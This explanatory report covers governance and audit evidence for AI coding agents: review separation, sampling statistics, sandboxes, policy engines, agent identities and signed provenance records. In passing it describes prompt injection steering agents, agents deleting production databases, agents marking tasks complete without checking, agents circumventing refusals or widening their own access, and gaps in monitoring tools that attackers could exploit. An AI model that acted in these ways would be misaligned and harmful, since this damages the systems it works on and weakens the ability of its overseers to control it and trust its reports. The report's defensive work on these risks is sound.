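SLSA also requires people to review the final version. If the agent edits rate_limit.py in response to a comment, the earlier approval does not cover the edit. This applies state binding to human review. Reviewing each new version could take up a lot of reviewers' time when an agent responds to every comment within minutes.

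### When agents write, review and deploy

Separation of duties is meant to force a dishonest employee to find an accomplice and to give a second reader a chance to catch an honest mistake. Suppose one agent writes the rate limit, another reviews it and a third deploys it. The log shows three names, but if all three agents run on the same model, under instructions Ada wrote and in an account she administers, Ada has in effect approved her own change.

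The first step is to give the agents separate credentials. The agent that writes a change should not be able to approve or deploy it, and the agent that reviews the change should not be able to edit it. An auditor can easily check this from the platform's access lists. AWS reportedly had no such barrier between its engineers and their tools. But separate credentials achieve little if one person can use them all, or if the reviewing agent approves everything it receives.

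Using different models to write and review changes may help catch unintentional mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 500 of 10,000 changes contain a fault, and the reviewing agent misses 20% of faults in general. If its blind spots are unrelated to the writer's, 100 faulty changes get through. If the two agents share blind spots, the reviewer might miss 60% of this writer's faults, and 300 get through. Buying the second model from another company may reduce the overlap, but both models may have learned from the same public code, so only experiments can show by how much.

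The instructions agents receive and the material they read also matter. A reviewing agent that starts from the writing agent's summary may accept any misunderstanding in it, so it would do better to start from the ticket, the diff and a fresh test run. Even then, an outdated wiki page like the one at Amazon could mislead both agents, and a prompt injection in the ticket could redirect both.

Having different owners matters most for protecting against fraud. If Ada can edit the reviewing agent's instructions, she can tell it to ignore one file, and the record will still show an approval. Someone outside her team should control those instructions, and any edit to them should need a second person's approval.

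An agent reviewer would not satisfy SLSA Level 4 because it is not a human, even if it had its own credentials, model, instructions and owner. It might satisfy CC8.1 if the auditor accepts the design. For systems that feed data into its accounts, a cautious company would keep human approval until its auditor agrees to an alternative.

### How an auditor tests the control

Auditors assess a control's design, meaning whether it would prevent or catch the error if everyone followed it, and its operating effectiveness, meaning whether people and programs followed it throughout the period. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers design on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers operation, often over six or twelve months.

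Suppose the company requires someone other than the author to approve every change before the merge. The auditor would first check the rule's design, including whether an administrator can bypass it, whether an approval still stands after the code changes, and whether an agent can approve under an employee's login. If any of these is possible, the rule fails on design, even if it has never happened.

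To test whether controls worked in practice, the auditor needs a complete list of changes. It is better to build this list from what reached production and trace each change back to a merge, an approval and a request. A list from the ticket system is not enough, because an unauthorized change may have no ticket. For a software factory, the list has to include commands that agents ran in production as well as code they merged. A complete list of merges would have missed the deletions at Replit and AWS, where the agents acted directly on live systems.

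The auditor then picks a sample and collects evidence for each item. For the rate limit, that would include the ticket, the commit's identifier, the test results for that exact commit, the approver's name, the time of approval, and a deployment record with the same identifier. If Ada's colleague approved at 9:30 and the agent edited the file at 9:40, the auditor records an exception.

Auditors can also repeat a control themselves, which they call re-performance. They can rerun the tests on the same commit or apply the same approval rule to the same data. They cannot repeat the agent's session this way, so they depend on the original record of what the agent did.

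Suppose the auditor samples 25 changes at random and finds no exceptions. To find the highest exception rate that is still consistent with this result at 90% confidence, the auditor solves for p:

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.10, so p = 1 − 0.10^(1/25) ≈ 0.088

If 8.8% of all changes broke the rule, a sample of 25 would contain no exceptions only one time in ten. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 8.8%. In a factory that merged 10,000 changes, that bound allows about 880 exceptions. The true number may well be zero, but the auditor cannot establish that from this sample. One exception in the sample would raise the bound to 14.7%.

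The bound on the exception rate hardly depends on how many changes the company makes. If a team makes 200 changes a year, a clean sample of 25 limits the likely number of exceptions to fewer than 20. If a factory produces 50 times as many changes with the same staff, the same sample allows for roughly 50 times as many exceptions. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would need to test 230 changes and find no exceptions.

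Random samples also tend to miss small groups of unusual changes. If 200 of the 10,000 changes went through an emergency route that skips review, a sample of 25 has a 60% chance of including none of them, so the auditor should sample that route separately.

Automatic controls usually need much less sampling. A program that blocks every merge without an approval does the same thing each time, so the auditor can test it once for each kind of case and then check that nobody altered it or switched it off. But an AI reviewer may pass a diff one day and reject the same diff the next, so auditors would have to sample its decisions as they do a person's. They should also sample separately before and after each change of model, because good results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

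### Testing every change by machine

An auditor with the right data can have a program check all 10,000 changes instead of a sample. The profession already accepts this kind of work in financial audits. The AICPA's non-binding answers on audit technology from October 2025 cover automated tools and ways to analyse whole populations, according to RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025).

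For each deployment, the program could look for a matching merge, compare the author with the approver, check that approval came before the merge, and confirm that the tests ran on the released version. Checking every deployment removes the sampling error. If three changes broke the rule, a sample of 25 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The program would flag all three, provided the records are right.

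The program can only compare what is in the records. It cannot determine whether Hansson read a pull request or only a summary of it, or whether the person using a login was its owner. It also cannot check a production command that left no record.

A field can also be filled in with something untrue. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions with coding agents, including 322 tasks on the agents' own to-do lists that the agents marked as complete after editing code. They found no check between the edit and the completion mark in 186 of these tasks (57.8%). The sample is small, and a program decided what counted as a check, but an auditor who accepted "complete" as proof would have passed all of those tasks.

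Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in the logs of 16 of the 45 sessions. A company that gives its auditor every transcript may therefore also hand over working credentials. If it removes them first, it has to show that it removed nothing else.

### Checking the output or qualifying the tool

Crowe's *AI for ICFR* observes that, in financial reporting, some managers use AI only as a productivity aid, while others rely on its output as part of a control. An agent that drafts the rate limit is an aid if someone then checks the code properly. But if the agent's approval allows the change to merge, the agent is part of the control, and the company needs evidence that the agent itself is reliable.

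Aviation has long had a formal version of this distinction. DO-178C is the main standard that regulators accept for showing that aircraft software is safe, and DO-330 is its companion on tools. A tool that automates a step needs no special approval if its output still goes through the usual reviews and tests. To drop or reduce those checks, the developer must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that particular use. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, could introduce an error into flight software, but developers seldom qualify one because they test the compiled program anyway.

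DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how the tool could do harm and how serious a failure of the aircraft's software would be. For the most critical software, a tool that could insert an error is at TQL-1. A tool that could only miss an error is at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 if the developer also uses its clean result to justify skipping other checks.

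By analogy, a coding agent needs no qualification if people and independent tests fully check its code. If the code ships without those checks, the agent resembles a TQL-1 tool. StrongDM's AI judge can miss errors but cannot introduce them, and the company relies on it instead of human review, so it resembles a TQL-4 tool. Aviation is more permissive than SLSA in one respect. DO-178C lets a tool replace the independent person who verifies the developer's work, provided the tool has first been qualified.

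Coding agents would have trouble earning qualification. It applies to a specific version of a tool, used for a specific purpose in a specific environment, and AI companies replace their models every few months. DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input. Under DO-330, a developer must also write requirements for the tool and test it against them, which is hard for a tool that accepts any request in plain English.

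A company outside aviation could instead plant faults in old changes and count how many its reviewing agent misses. If the agent caught all 230 of 230 planted faults, the same arithmetic would support a miss rate of at most 1%, with 90% confidence. The result would hold only for that model and for faults like the planted ones.

Output checking is also more thorough in aviation than in most companies. Flight software has detailed requirements, and developers must trace tests to each of them. The rate-limit ticket had two acceptance checks, and code that failed on four servers could pass both. A company that relies on checking instead of qualification needs to make sure its checks would detect such a fault.

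### What audit and standards bodies have said about agents

The AICPA has been the most active of the US accounting bodies. In October 2026 it issued a practice aid on AI in audits of financial statements. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. Using an order system that agents maintain would seem to count as such reliance. The AICPA still plans to add detail on how to evaluate audit evidence when a company uses AI, which is the guidance a factory's auditor most needs.

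The AICPA has also published guidance on how a company's use of AI can affect a SOC 2 examination. *The future of SOC reporting*, from the accounting firm KPMG, includes AI in "development activities" among the uses that may matter. CPA Practice Advisor's *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* warns that older reports may not cover how models behave or what controls apply to prompts.

A larger revision of SOC 2 is under way. The AICPA's draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and automated decisions, among other matters (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). An auditor could use the point on prompt manipulation to ask how a factory screens the tickets its agents read, but Umesh's list has no item on who may approve a change. In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how companies describe their systems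 in SOC 2 reports (isaacobannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A good description of a factory would state which steps agents perform and which people can overrule them.

The AICPA has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification that covers the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification might help a company choose an agent, but it would not show who approved a particular change the agent wrote.

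The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States, has moved more slowly. Board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that it had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The board got new leadership early in 2026 and asked for advice on its plans. AI was among the main concerns in the dozens of letters it received, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The board updated its agendas in October, but it has no standard on what evidence an agent's change must leave. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* notes that older standards still largely govern AI tools.

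Many companies build their financial controls on a framework from COSO, a committee whose sponsors include the AICPA and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In February 2026, COSO published guidance on controls over generative AI that sorts uses into eight types, including orchestration, judgment and monitoring (COSO, 2026). Writing software is not one of the eight, although a software factory would use several of them. The IIA updated its own framework for auditing AI in 2024, and ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, introduced a credential in AI auditing in 2025. Both cover auditing AI, a broader subject than evidence for a code change.

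In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The catalogue already contains the change control CM-3, so the adapted version would be a natural place to settle what agents may test and approve. In February 2026 NIST also began a standards initiative for AI agents, with early work on their identity and authorization. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers how a whole organization manages AI, and a companion from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify against it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a company has a system for managing AI, but an auditor would still have to examine individual changes to see whether the software factory followed that system.

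The AICPA will take comments on its draft of new SOC 2 criteria until January 15, 2027. If it adopts them, they will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may use them earlier. Until then, a company that wants an agent's approval to count under SOC 2 has to persuade its own auditor under the 2017 criteria.

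## Design proposals: limiting what an agent may do on a task

A check at the merge comes too late to stop an agent from reading customer data or deleting a database while it works. Several designs from 2026 therefore limit the agent's actions in advance. They turn a company's written policy into restrictions on a particular task, which programs outside the agent enforce whatever the agent decides.

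### Why an instruction is not a control

Most companies start by writing rules for the agent in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The harness adds this file to the text the model reads, along with the ticket, the code and any documents the agent opens. The model usually follows a rule such as "Do not touch production", but nothing forces it to. *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, the July 2026 draft of Agent Baseline, points out that a model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions planted in other material. Familusi, Manning and colleagues, who wrote the draft, work at Docker, Keycard and Snyk, which all sell products for securing agents.

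A written rule can also fail without an attacker, as Replit's code freeze did. Keycard's *Agent Baseline* draws a similar lesson from incidents in 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic. In both, the company gave an agent an objective in a cybersecurity test, and the surrounding systems failed to enforce the agent's limits.

Developers also seem to neglect these files. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 files that configure agents. About 58% had never changed after their first commit. Only 31 declared which tools an agent could use, though the program that searched for these declarations was unreliable. Madatha's main finding, that 10.1% of configuration files are exact copies of files in other repositories, does not show how often developers copy rules for agents, because four-fifths of the files in that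 calculation are GitHub workflows, which automate jobs such as testing.

### Separating the request from the permission

In Agent Baseline's Secure Software Factory, "the agent proposes, policy authorizes, and infrastructure enforces". The agent asks for the access it expects to need. An authorization service compares the request with the company's policy and grants all, some or none of it. A sandbox and a network proxy then enforce the grant, and the agent cannot change their settings.

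A capability profile sets the most that an agent may ever do on one kind of work, such as maintaining the order service. The scope for a single task is narrower. An agent working for Ada should not gain access that she lacks, so the grant has to fit inside the overlap of two sets of permissions:

task scope ⊆ agent's profile ∩ Ada's own authority

Here is how the rate-limit ticket, FIN-3678, might pass through the four boundaries, again with invented details:

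| Boundary | What the agent requests | What the service grants |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: where its code runs | Write access to the whole repository | Read everything; write only to the order code and its tests |
| Network: what it can reach | The code host, the package store and the internet | The code host and the package store |
| Supply chain: which components it can use | The newest version of a rate-limiting package | The version the company has approved |
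| Identity and access: whom it acts for and what it may do | Permission to push to any branch | Permission to push to one branch for two hours, on Ada's behalf |

The sandbox holds a copy of the repository and a test database, but none of Ada's other files or passwords. The agent can run any command inside it without asking. Familusi and colleagues prefer this to approving commands one at a time, because a person who approves "run fix.py" cannot see what the program will do. The company destroys the sandbox after the task, so nothing left in it can affect the next task.

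The network proxy blocks every destination the company has not approved, so an agent that found a production password in a configuration file could not use it to connect to the database. Approved destinations remain a risk, though, because an agent that is allowed to push code can also push a secret with it. Familusi and colleagues concede that a data thief would use the same channels as package downloads and code pushes.

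The supply-chain boundary covers packages, models, tools and skills. Madatha notes that models often invent package names and that attackers publish malicious packages under those names. A firewall that supplies only approved versions would block them. Skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a type of work, are harder to control. Copying a text file into the right folder is enough to activate one, so there is no installation step at which to check it. Familusi and colleagues propose recording exactly which version the company approved and comparing the file with that record whenever an agent loads it.

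The programs that enforce these boundaries can themselves have flaws. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a now-fixed flaw in Docker's sandbox product that could send a developer's real access key to an attacker.

Aleyner (2026), in *From baseline to Secure Software Factory*, says that practitioners from seven companies wrote the architecture. The companies include Docker, where Aleyner works, and Keycard. Docker sells sandboxes and Keycard sells identity controls for agents, so the authors have a commercial interest in these boundaries. The architecture comes with no results from a factory that uses it.

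### When the agent needs more access

Suppose the agent queries production data to see how often real customers place orders and check whether a bucket of 10 tokens is large enough. That data is outside its scope, so the proxy blocks the query. Agent Baseline gives a similar example, in which an agent is allowed to read one service's logs and decides it needs another's. The block remains until a new authorization decision lifts it.

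Familusi and colleagues recommend that a refusal include its reason and a permitted way forward, since an agent told only "no" may retry or look for a way around the refusal. Here the agent could submit a second request for 15 minutes of read-only access to hourly order counts, without customers' names. The person responsible for the order data would decide. If she agrees, the access expires automatically, and the service records who asked, why, and who approved. If she refuses, the agent can keep the number in the ticket or stop.

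Ada could approve this request herself only if she had authority over the data. A rule could automatically approve routine cases, such as counts that contain no personal information. But if the agent finds that the limit needs a new shared database, the ticket requires it to stop and ask. Someone then has to decide whether the agent may have the access and whether the company still wants the work at its new cost.

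### Writing the policy as code

A rule for the rate-limit task could be this short:

```
allow a write when
    the agent is on the approved list
    and the ticket is open
    and the file is in orders/ or tests/orders/
    and the grant has not expired
otherwise deny
```

A program can decide each line by comparing fields. The last line makes the rule fail closed, so it denies the write if a field is missing or the program cannot check it. Even a simple comparison needs care, because a path such as "orders/../payments/charge.py" begins with "orders/", but the two dots lead out of that folder and into the payments code. Madatha's system works out where a path leads before it compares anything.

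Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, in public preview, is a general engine for such rules. The program running the agent submits the policy and a description of the proposed action and its circumstances, and the engine returns a verdict. The same inputs always give the same verdict, so an auditor could re-perform a decision months later if the company had kept the inputs and the policy. The engine relies on the program to carry out the verdict, so a rule has no effect if an attacker controls that program. This is a good reason to enforce the most important limits outside the sandbox.

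Many policies reduce only partly to fields:

| Company policy | What a program can compare | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved models may write code | The model's name with a list | Which models deserve approval |
| Agents may not reach production | The destination with a list | Which systems count as production |
| Changes must stay within the ticket | The changed files with the permitted folders | Whether each edit serves the ticket's goal |
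| Agents may not weaken tests | Whether a test file changed | Whether the new tests check less |
| Agents may use customer data only when necessary | The data's label with the task's approvals | Whether the task needs the data |

Someone has to make these judgements before the program can compare anything. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an authorization profile that turns company policy into an operational mandate for each agent deployment.

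Rules that check one action at a time can also miss a dangerous combination. Familusi and colleagues cite the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and communication with the outside world. A prompt injection can make an agent with all three leak data, even if the company had good reasons to allow each one. A program can catch this if the fields it checks include what the agent has already done during the run. For example, a rule could block outside communication once the agent has read both a public bug report and customer records.

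### Whose authority the agent carries

According to Familusi and colleagues, most agents today log in as an existing user. If an engineer can delete the order database, her agent can too, and the deletion will appear under her name in the database's log. Amazon's Kiro deleted an environment while using an engineer's role that had overly broad permissions. A ticket that permits edits to only two folders does little good if the agent's login gives it access to everything else.

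The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, which the system links to Ada and the ticket for a single run. GitLab, which hosts code and runs the pipeline around it, calls this a composite identity. The agent can use a resource only if both it and the person who instructed it are authorized to do so. The agent therefore does not gain Ada's administrator rights, and a trainee cannot use it to reach systems closed to trainees.

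Shared agents need this separation even more. If Alice and Bob both send work to an agent that uses one account for everybody, text in Alice's repository could lead it to use access meant for Bob. Huszcza (2026), in *The Agent Baseline*, identifies this as Norm Hardy's 1988 "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. Here too, telling the model to keep their work apart does not enforce the separation.

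When one agent delegates to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first, and usually less. For example, an orchestrator might be able to start jobs across the whole order service, while the coding agent it launches can write only to the rate limiter. If a schedule starts the job at midnight, Familusi and colleagues would record an approved purpose and an accountable owner rather than imply that Ada was present.

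The proposals would also keep credentials out of the agent's files and context. A broker or proxy supplies a short-lived credential when the agent makes a permitted request, so a prompt injection cannot expose a key. Narrow permissions matter more than short lifetimes, because expiry does not limit the damage an agent can do while the credential still works. The agent that deleted a startup's production database and backups in April took nine seconds, so a ten-minute credential with the same permissions would not have prevented it.

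Credentials that expire help when a company has to stop an agent. Shutting down the agent's sandbox doesn't disable credentials the agent copied elsewhere, which keep working until they expire or are revoked. The company therefore also has to revoke the run's credentials, including any the agent passed to others.

### A deterministic control plane

Madatha, of the IT services company Happiest Minds Technologies, built Rel(AI)Build, a system that runs on top of existing harnesses and manages the files that give each agent its instructions and tools. Ordinary code makes all the system's decisions, because Madatha argues that one unpredictable component cannot be trusted to control another.

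Before installing an agent's definition file, the system computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and stops if it doesn't match the approved version's hash. Each agent belongs to one of five tiers, from read-only to orchestrator. Installation fails if a read-only agent's file lists a tool for running commands. Where the harness allows it, the system also checks commands against patterns from past attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately.

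Rel(AI)Build also divides work on a feature into phases that agents must complete in order, and requires human approval at four points. An agent gets three attempts to fix its own errors in a phase before a person has to step in. A separate file links each acceptance criterion to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

Madatha tested the controls on planted violations. The system caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with tools above their tier, and all 20 forbidden commands and file paths. As Madatha says, this shows only that the detectors catch inputs made for them to catch. The paper has no trial with developers and no measurement of how much the phases slow them down.

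The design also has several gaps:

- **Enforcement depends on the harness.** Claude Code and Cursor can run the command check before an agent acts. Madatha reports that Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce an agent's declared permissions while it runs.
- **Agents report their own edits.** The link between a criterion and a file exists only if the agent declares it. The system flags an undeclared edit later but does not prevent it.
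- **The log can lose entries unnoticed.** Madatha calls the log hash-chained, but the verification procedure in the paper checks each line only against its own hash. Someone could delete a line and every remaining line would still pass.
- **Small changes to instructions look safe.** The system measures how far an agent's instructions have drifted by dividing the number of distinct words two versions share by the number in both together. If the original has 100 distinct words, adding one gives 100/101, or 0.99, which counts as low risk. An attacker could add up to 66 new words before the score fell below 0.60, the level that triggers human review.

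The hash check partly closes the last gap because it detects any edit after approval. It does not help if a reviewer approves a harmful edit because the drift score is low. Rel(AI)Build is better at controlling which agents a company installs than at limiting what a running agent can reach. A company that used it would still need a sandbox and a network proxy.

### What GitLab and GitHub offer

Companies can already buy some of these controls. On GitLab, a group's owner can let each agent tool run freely, make it ask a person first, or block it. A project can tighten its group's rules but cannot loosen them. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, agents get no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, but a tool with no rule set runs freely. GitLab's description of the beta version instead lists "ask" as the default for tools that write or delete. It is safer for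 customers to set every rule explicitly.

A bigger gap, according to the July 2026 text of GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, is that GitLab enforced the rules in its chat and in code editors, but not when agents, including its Duo Developer agent, ran on the servers that carry out pipeline jobs. The rules therefore covered work that a developer was probably watching, but not the unattended runs that make up a software factory.

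Those remote runs can have network limits. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* explains that a project lists its permitted destinations in a configuration file guarded by branch protection and merge approvals. The file sits in the same repository as the code, so if a company lets agents' changes merge automatically, an agent might be able to widen its own network access through an ordinary pull request. Edits to this file should therefore always need a person's approval. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* avoids the problem because only the operator of the host machine can change the policy, and the agent cannot request a change.

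Recording is partly optional too. A customer that runs its own AI gateway, the server through which agents reach their models, must turn on audit event forwarding. If it doesn't, the dashboard records no audit events, according to GitLab's *Audit AI events*. GitLab's *PMM What's Shipping* describes optional settings that ban custom agents or agents from outside the organization.

GitLab has been adding to these controls quickly. In June it began a private beta of a system that gives an agent only the parts of a repository its task needs (SecurityBrief UK, *GitLab unveils tools for governed agentic software delivery*, 2026). The server that connects outside agents to GitLab became generally available in version 19.5, released on October 15 (InfoQ, *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform*, 2026). Koch (2026) found in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*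 that GitLab's allow, ask and deny rules cover agents that connect through this server.

GitHub made local sandboxing for its Copilot agent generally available on October 7, at no extra cost. Lee (2026) reports in *Governance Is Getting Bundled Too. Your Evidence Shouldn’t Be* that organizations can set access restrictions that their developers cannot weaken. Koch adds that a repository can have hooks, small programs that run before a tool does and can approve or refuse its use. In both cases the company has to choose the restrictions and turn them on. Lee, a consultant who sells his own delivery product, points out that the team must also decide who may approve exceptions and must verify that the restrictions were in force during a given run. An auditor would need evidence of this for each run, because a screenshot of the current settings does not show what they were during an earlier run.

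### Fatigue, friction and permitted mistakes

People stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Familusi and colleagues describe a developer who tires of the prompts, allows common commands, widens the agent's access and finally turns off the sandbox. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 changes a year, or 40 per working day, and each run requires five approvals. Somebody would have to answer 200 requests a day, and would probably soon approve them without reading them.

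Huszcza, who works at Snyk and helped write Agent Baseline, argues that a good boundary reduces prompts because harmless commands no longer need approval. That is plausible, but Huszcza gives no figures, and a boundary will reduce prompts only if most tasks fit their profiles. If 5% of the 10,000 changes need extra access, people must make two decisions per working day. At 40%, they must make 16, and many agents will sit idle until someone responds. A company could measure this share during a trial before it lets agents work overnight.

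A profile that is too narrow leads people to click "always allow", while one that is too broad gives the agent access it does not need. Familusi and colleagues claim that an agent with extra access will start to use it and plan its work differently as a result. They offer no experiment to support this, but limiting access is sensible even if they are wrong, since it also limits the harm from mistakes. Huszcza recommends looking at what access agents use before writing their profiles. Past use is an imperfect guide, because an agent that has always had too much access may habitually use more than its tasks require.

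NVIDIA allows agents more autonomy only where limits are stronger. Its *Security And Governance Model* permits approved unattended agents in a managed workspace, where the network blocks unlisted destinations, but not on a developer's laptop. Developers also need a separate entitlement to run agents unattended. This seems better than one profile for everyone, though a company still has to stop teams from gradually adopting the broadest profile available.

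Even perfect enforcement would let some bad changes through. No access rule would have stopped the agent that kept its token buckets in each server's memory, because it wrote only to permitted files, used approved packages and stayed within its two-hour limit. An agent pursuing the wrong goal could also take a series of steps that each look legitimate.

Familusi and colleagues therefore want companies to check the outcome as well, and to check it in advance when an action is irreversible. They would combine fixed rules with AI-based checks. Under Madatha's principle, a company could not rely on an AI check as a control, but comparing fields won't show whether a rate limit will hold across four servers unless somebody has thought to write a test for it. To catch faults that nobody has anticipated, a company has to rely on the judgement of a person, an AI reviewer, or both.

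## Design proposals: a record linking each change to the agent session behind it

A person judging the rate limit usually starts from the commit. In Git, the version control system most companies use, a commit records the state of the files and the identifiers of the commits before it, which is enough to reconstruct every changed line. It doesn't record the model, the tools, the prompt, the guidelines the agent read or anything the harness refused. If the network proxy blocked the agent's query for customer data, the commit wouldn't show the attempt.

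Two existing kinds of record contain information that a commit does not. A bill of materials lists the components in a finished program, in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. If someone finds a flaw in a package, the company can search these lists for every product that contains the package. Build provenance records how the program was built from its source code, including which build system ran and on which inputs.

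Neither covers what happened before the commit. Kainan and Hershman point out that a bill of materials can list a model as a component without identifying the session that used it. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) describes the same limit in the main provenance tools, which record who performed a build or release step but not what happened while an agent was writing the code. A company can therefore find the products affected by a malicious package, but if it learns that attackers had taken over a tool its agents used in April, it has no way to find the changes those agents made.

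### Digests, signatures and envelopes

The proposals for closing this gap borrow most of their parts from supply-chain security.

The smallest part is the digest, or hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character digest. Changing one comma in the file changes the digest completely, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same digest, so it identifies one exact version. A Git commit's identifier is a digest, so evidence that cites it applies only to that state of the code.

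The signer of an attestation signs it with a private key that no one else should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

To be useful, the signed message needs a predictable layout. in-toto, an open-source project, supplies one for claims about how people and programs produced a piece of software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields:

- **Type:** the version of the format.
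- **Subject:** the software that the claim is about, identified by digest.
- **Predicate type:** the kind of claim, such as a build record or a vulnerability scan.
- **Predicate:** the claim itself.

Software matches a statement to its subject only by digest, and the subject's name is just a label. A statement labelled "order service" that carries another program's digest is about that other program. A subject can have digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one is enough. The company therefore has to decide which functions it accepts, or an attacker could forge a match on the weakest one.

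The statement then goes into a signed envelope in a format called DSSE, together with a label for the type of content and one or more signatures. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, each signature covers this string:

"DSSEv1" + length of type + type + length of content + content

Signing the type along with the content stops someone from passing the signed bytes to a program as a different kind of document. The lengths determine where each part ends.

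in-toto maintains a set of vetted predicate types and takes proposals for new ones. Kainan and Hershman wrote their own because, they argue, in-toto had no established way to state that certain agent sessions affected a certain commit.

### Agentic Process Evidence

Their design, Agentic Process Evidence, consists of a log for each session and one signed statement for the change.

A session log must contain an identifier, the harness's name and version, and at least one timed event. Kainan and Hershman want it to include as much as the harness can record, including prompts, written reasoning, and tool calls with their inputs and results. In their sample log for ticket FIN-3678, Ada's prompt arrives at 08:51:02. The agent reads the development guidelines eight seconds later, looks up the service's addresses, and writes rate_limit.py at 08:51:18. The session ends within about a minute.

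The commit does not exist yet when a session starts, so the link has to come afterwards. Once someone commits, a program attached to the harness uploads the logs, computes their digests and signs a statement whose subject is the commit. Shortened, the statement for the rate limit looks like this:

| Field | Value for the rate limit | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Commit bf02510… | Yes |
| Process type | Code development | Yes |
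| Harness | Cursor 3.5.33 | Yes |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| Session logs | Three logs, each with a digest | For code changes |
| Tools | Read, Write, list of addresses | No |
| Context | Development and architecture guidelines, with digests | No |
| Task | FIN-3678, Rate limit POST /api/orders | No |
| Result | Completed | Yes |
| Owner | ada@myorg.com | Yes |
| Reviewer | ada@myorg.com | If a developer worked with the agent |
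| Start and end | April 8, 2026, 08:51:02 to 09:10:44 | Yes |

The model field is optional, which is odd because one of the main criticisms of commits in the paper is that they lack this information. A company that allows only approved models would have to reject any statement that leaves the field out. The field can hold both the model that the harness requested and the exact version that responded, which would help an auditor take separate samples from before and after a change of model.

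The owner field is always required, which is the design's best feature for accountability. But for unattended factories, Kainan and Hershman define the owner as the identity the agent runs as. Agent Baseline recommends giving each agent its own identity, so a company that did both could list an agent as the owner of its own change. The owner field should always hold a person or a team. The format also has no dedicated field for test results, so those need a separate statement.

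A gate outside the agent checks each change before deployment. It takes the commit's identifier from the hosting platform, fetches the statement about that commit, and checks the statement's signature against a list of authorized signers. It then downloads each session log and compares its digest with the one in the statement. After these checks, it applies the company's policy, for example that the reviewer and the owner must be different people. A missing statement, a bad signature or an altered log blocks the release. If the gate can't find a statement, it has to report a failure, because GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if the result is "skipped" or "neutral".

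The design adds a second signed statement for rules written in prose, such as an architecture guideline. An AI evaluator reads the session logs, compares them with the guideline, and records its verdict and which version of the evaluator was used. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that any such evaluator has an error rate.

The company can also search the stored records in the other direction. If it learns that attackers controlled a tool in April, it can look up every session that used the tool and every commit from those sessions.

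Developers often rewrite commits before a merge, for instance by combining five into one. The rewritten commit has a new identifier, so evidence attached to the original commits no longer matches. Kainan and Hershman advise attaching the evidence to the commit that reaches the main branch. That works for a deployment gate, but a merge gate has to decide before that commit exists, so it would need a separate statement about the proposed version.

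JFrog already sells much of this technology. Its product documentation, *Evidence Envelope*, describes the same kind of envelope and payload. It calls the signed result "tamper-proof", which is too strong because a signature reveals alterations but does not prevent them. Kainan and Hershman's paper is more careful about this, but it has no operating results, so nobody knows yet how often the link between session and commit would break in a busy repository.

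### Hash chains and Soei's ledger

In this design the signature comes at the end, when the process is complete. A run may last for hours, and someone could edit the log in the meantime. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by computing each event's digest from the event and the digest before it:

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th event, h(i) is its digest, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first event uses a fixed starting value. In the following example, with invented digests cut to four characters, someone changes the second event to hide a refusal:

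| Event as first written | Digest | Event after the edit | Recomputed digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the guidelines | 4c1e | Unchanged | 4c1e |
| 2. Proxy refuses a query to the customer database | 9a07 | Agent queries the test database | d3b8 |
| 3. Agent writes rate_limit.py | 52fd | Unchanged | 81c6 |

If the editor leaves the stored digests alone, verification fails at event 2. If he replaces 9a07 with d3b8, it fails at event 3, because 52fd depended on the old value. To pass verification, he has to recompute every later digest in the log, but anyone who kept a copy of 52fd can then see that the history has changed.

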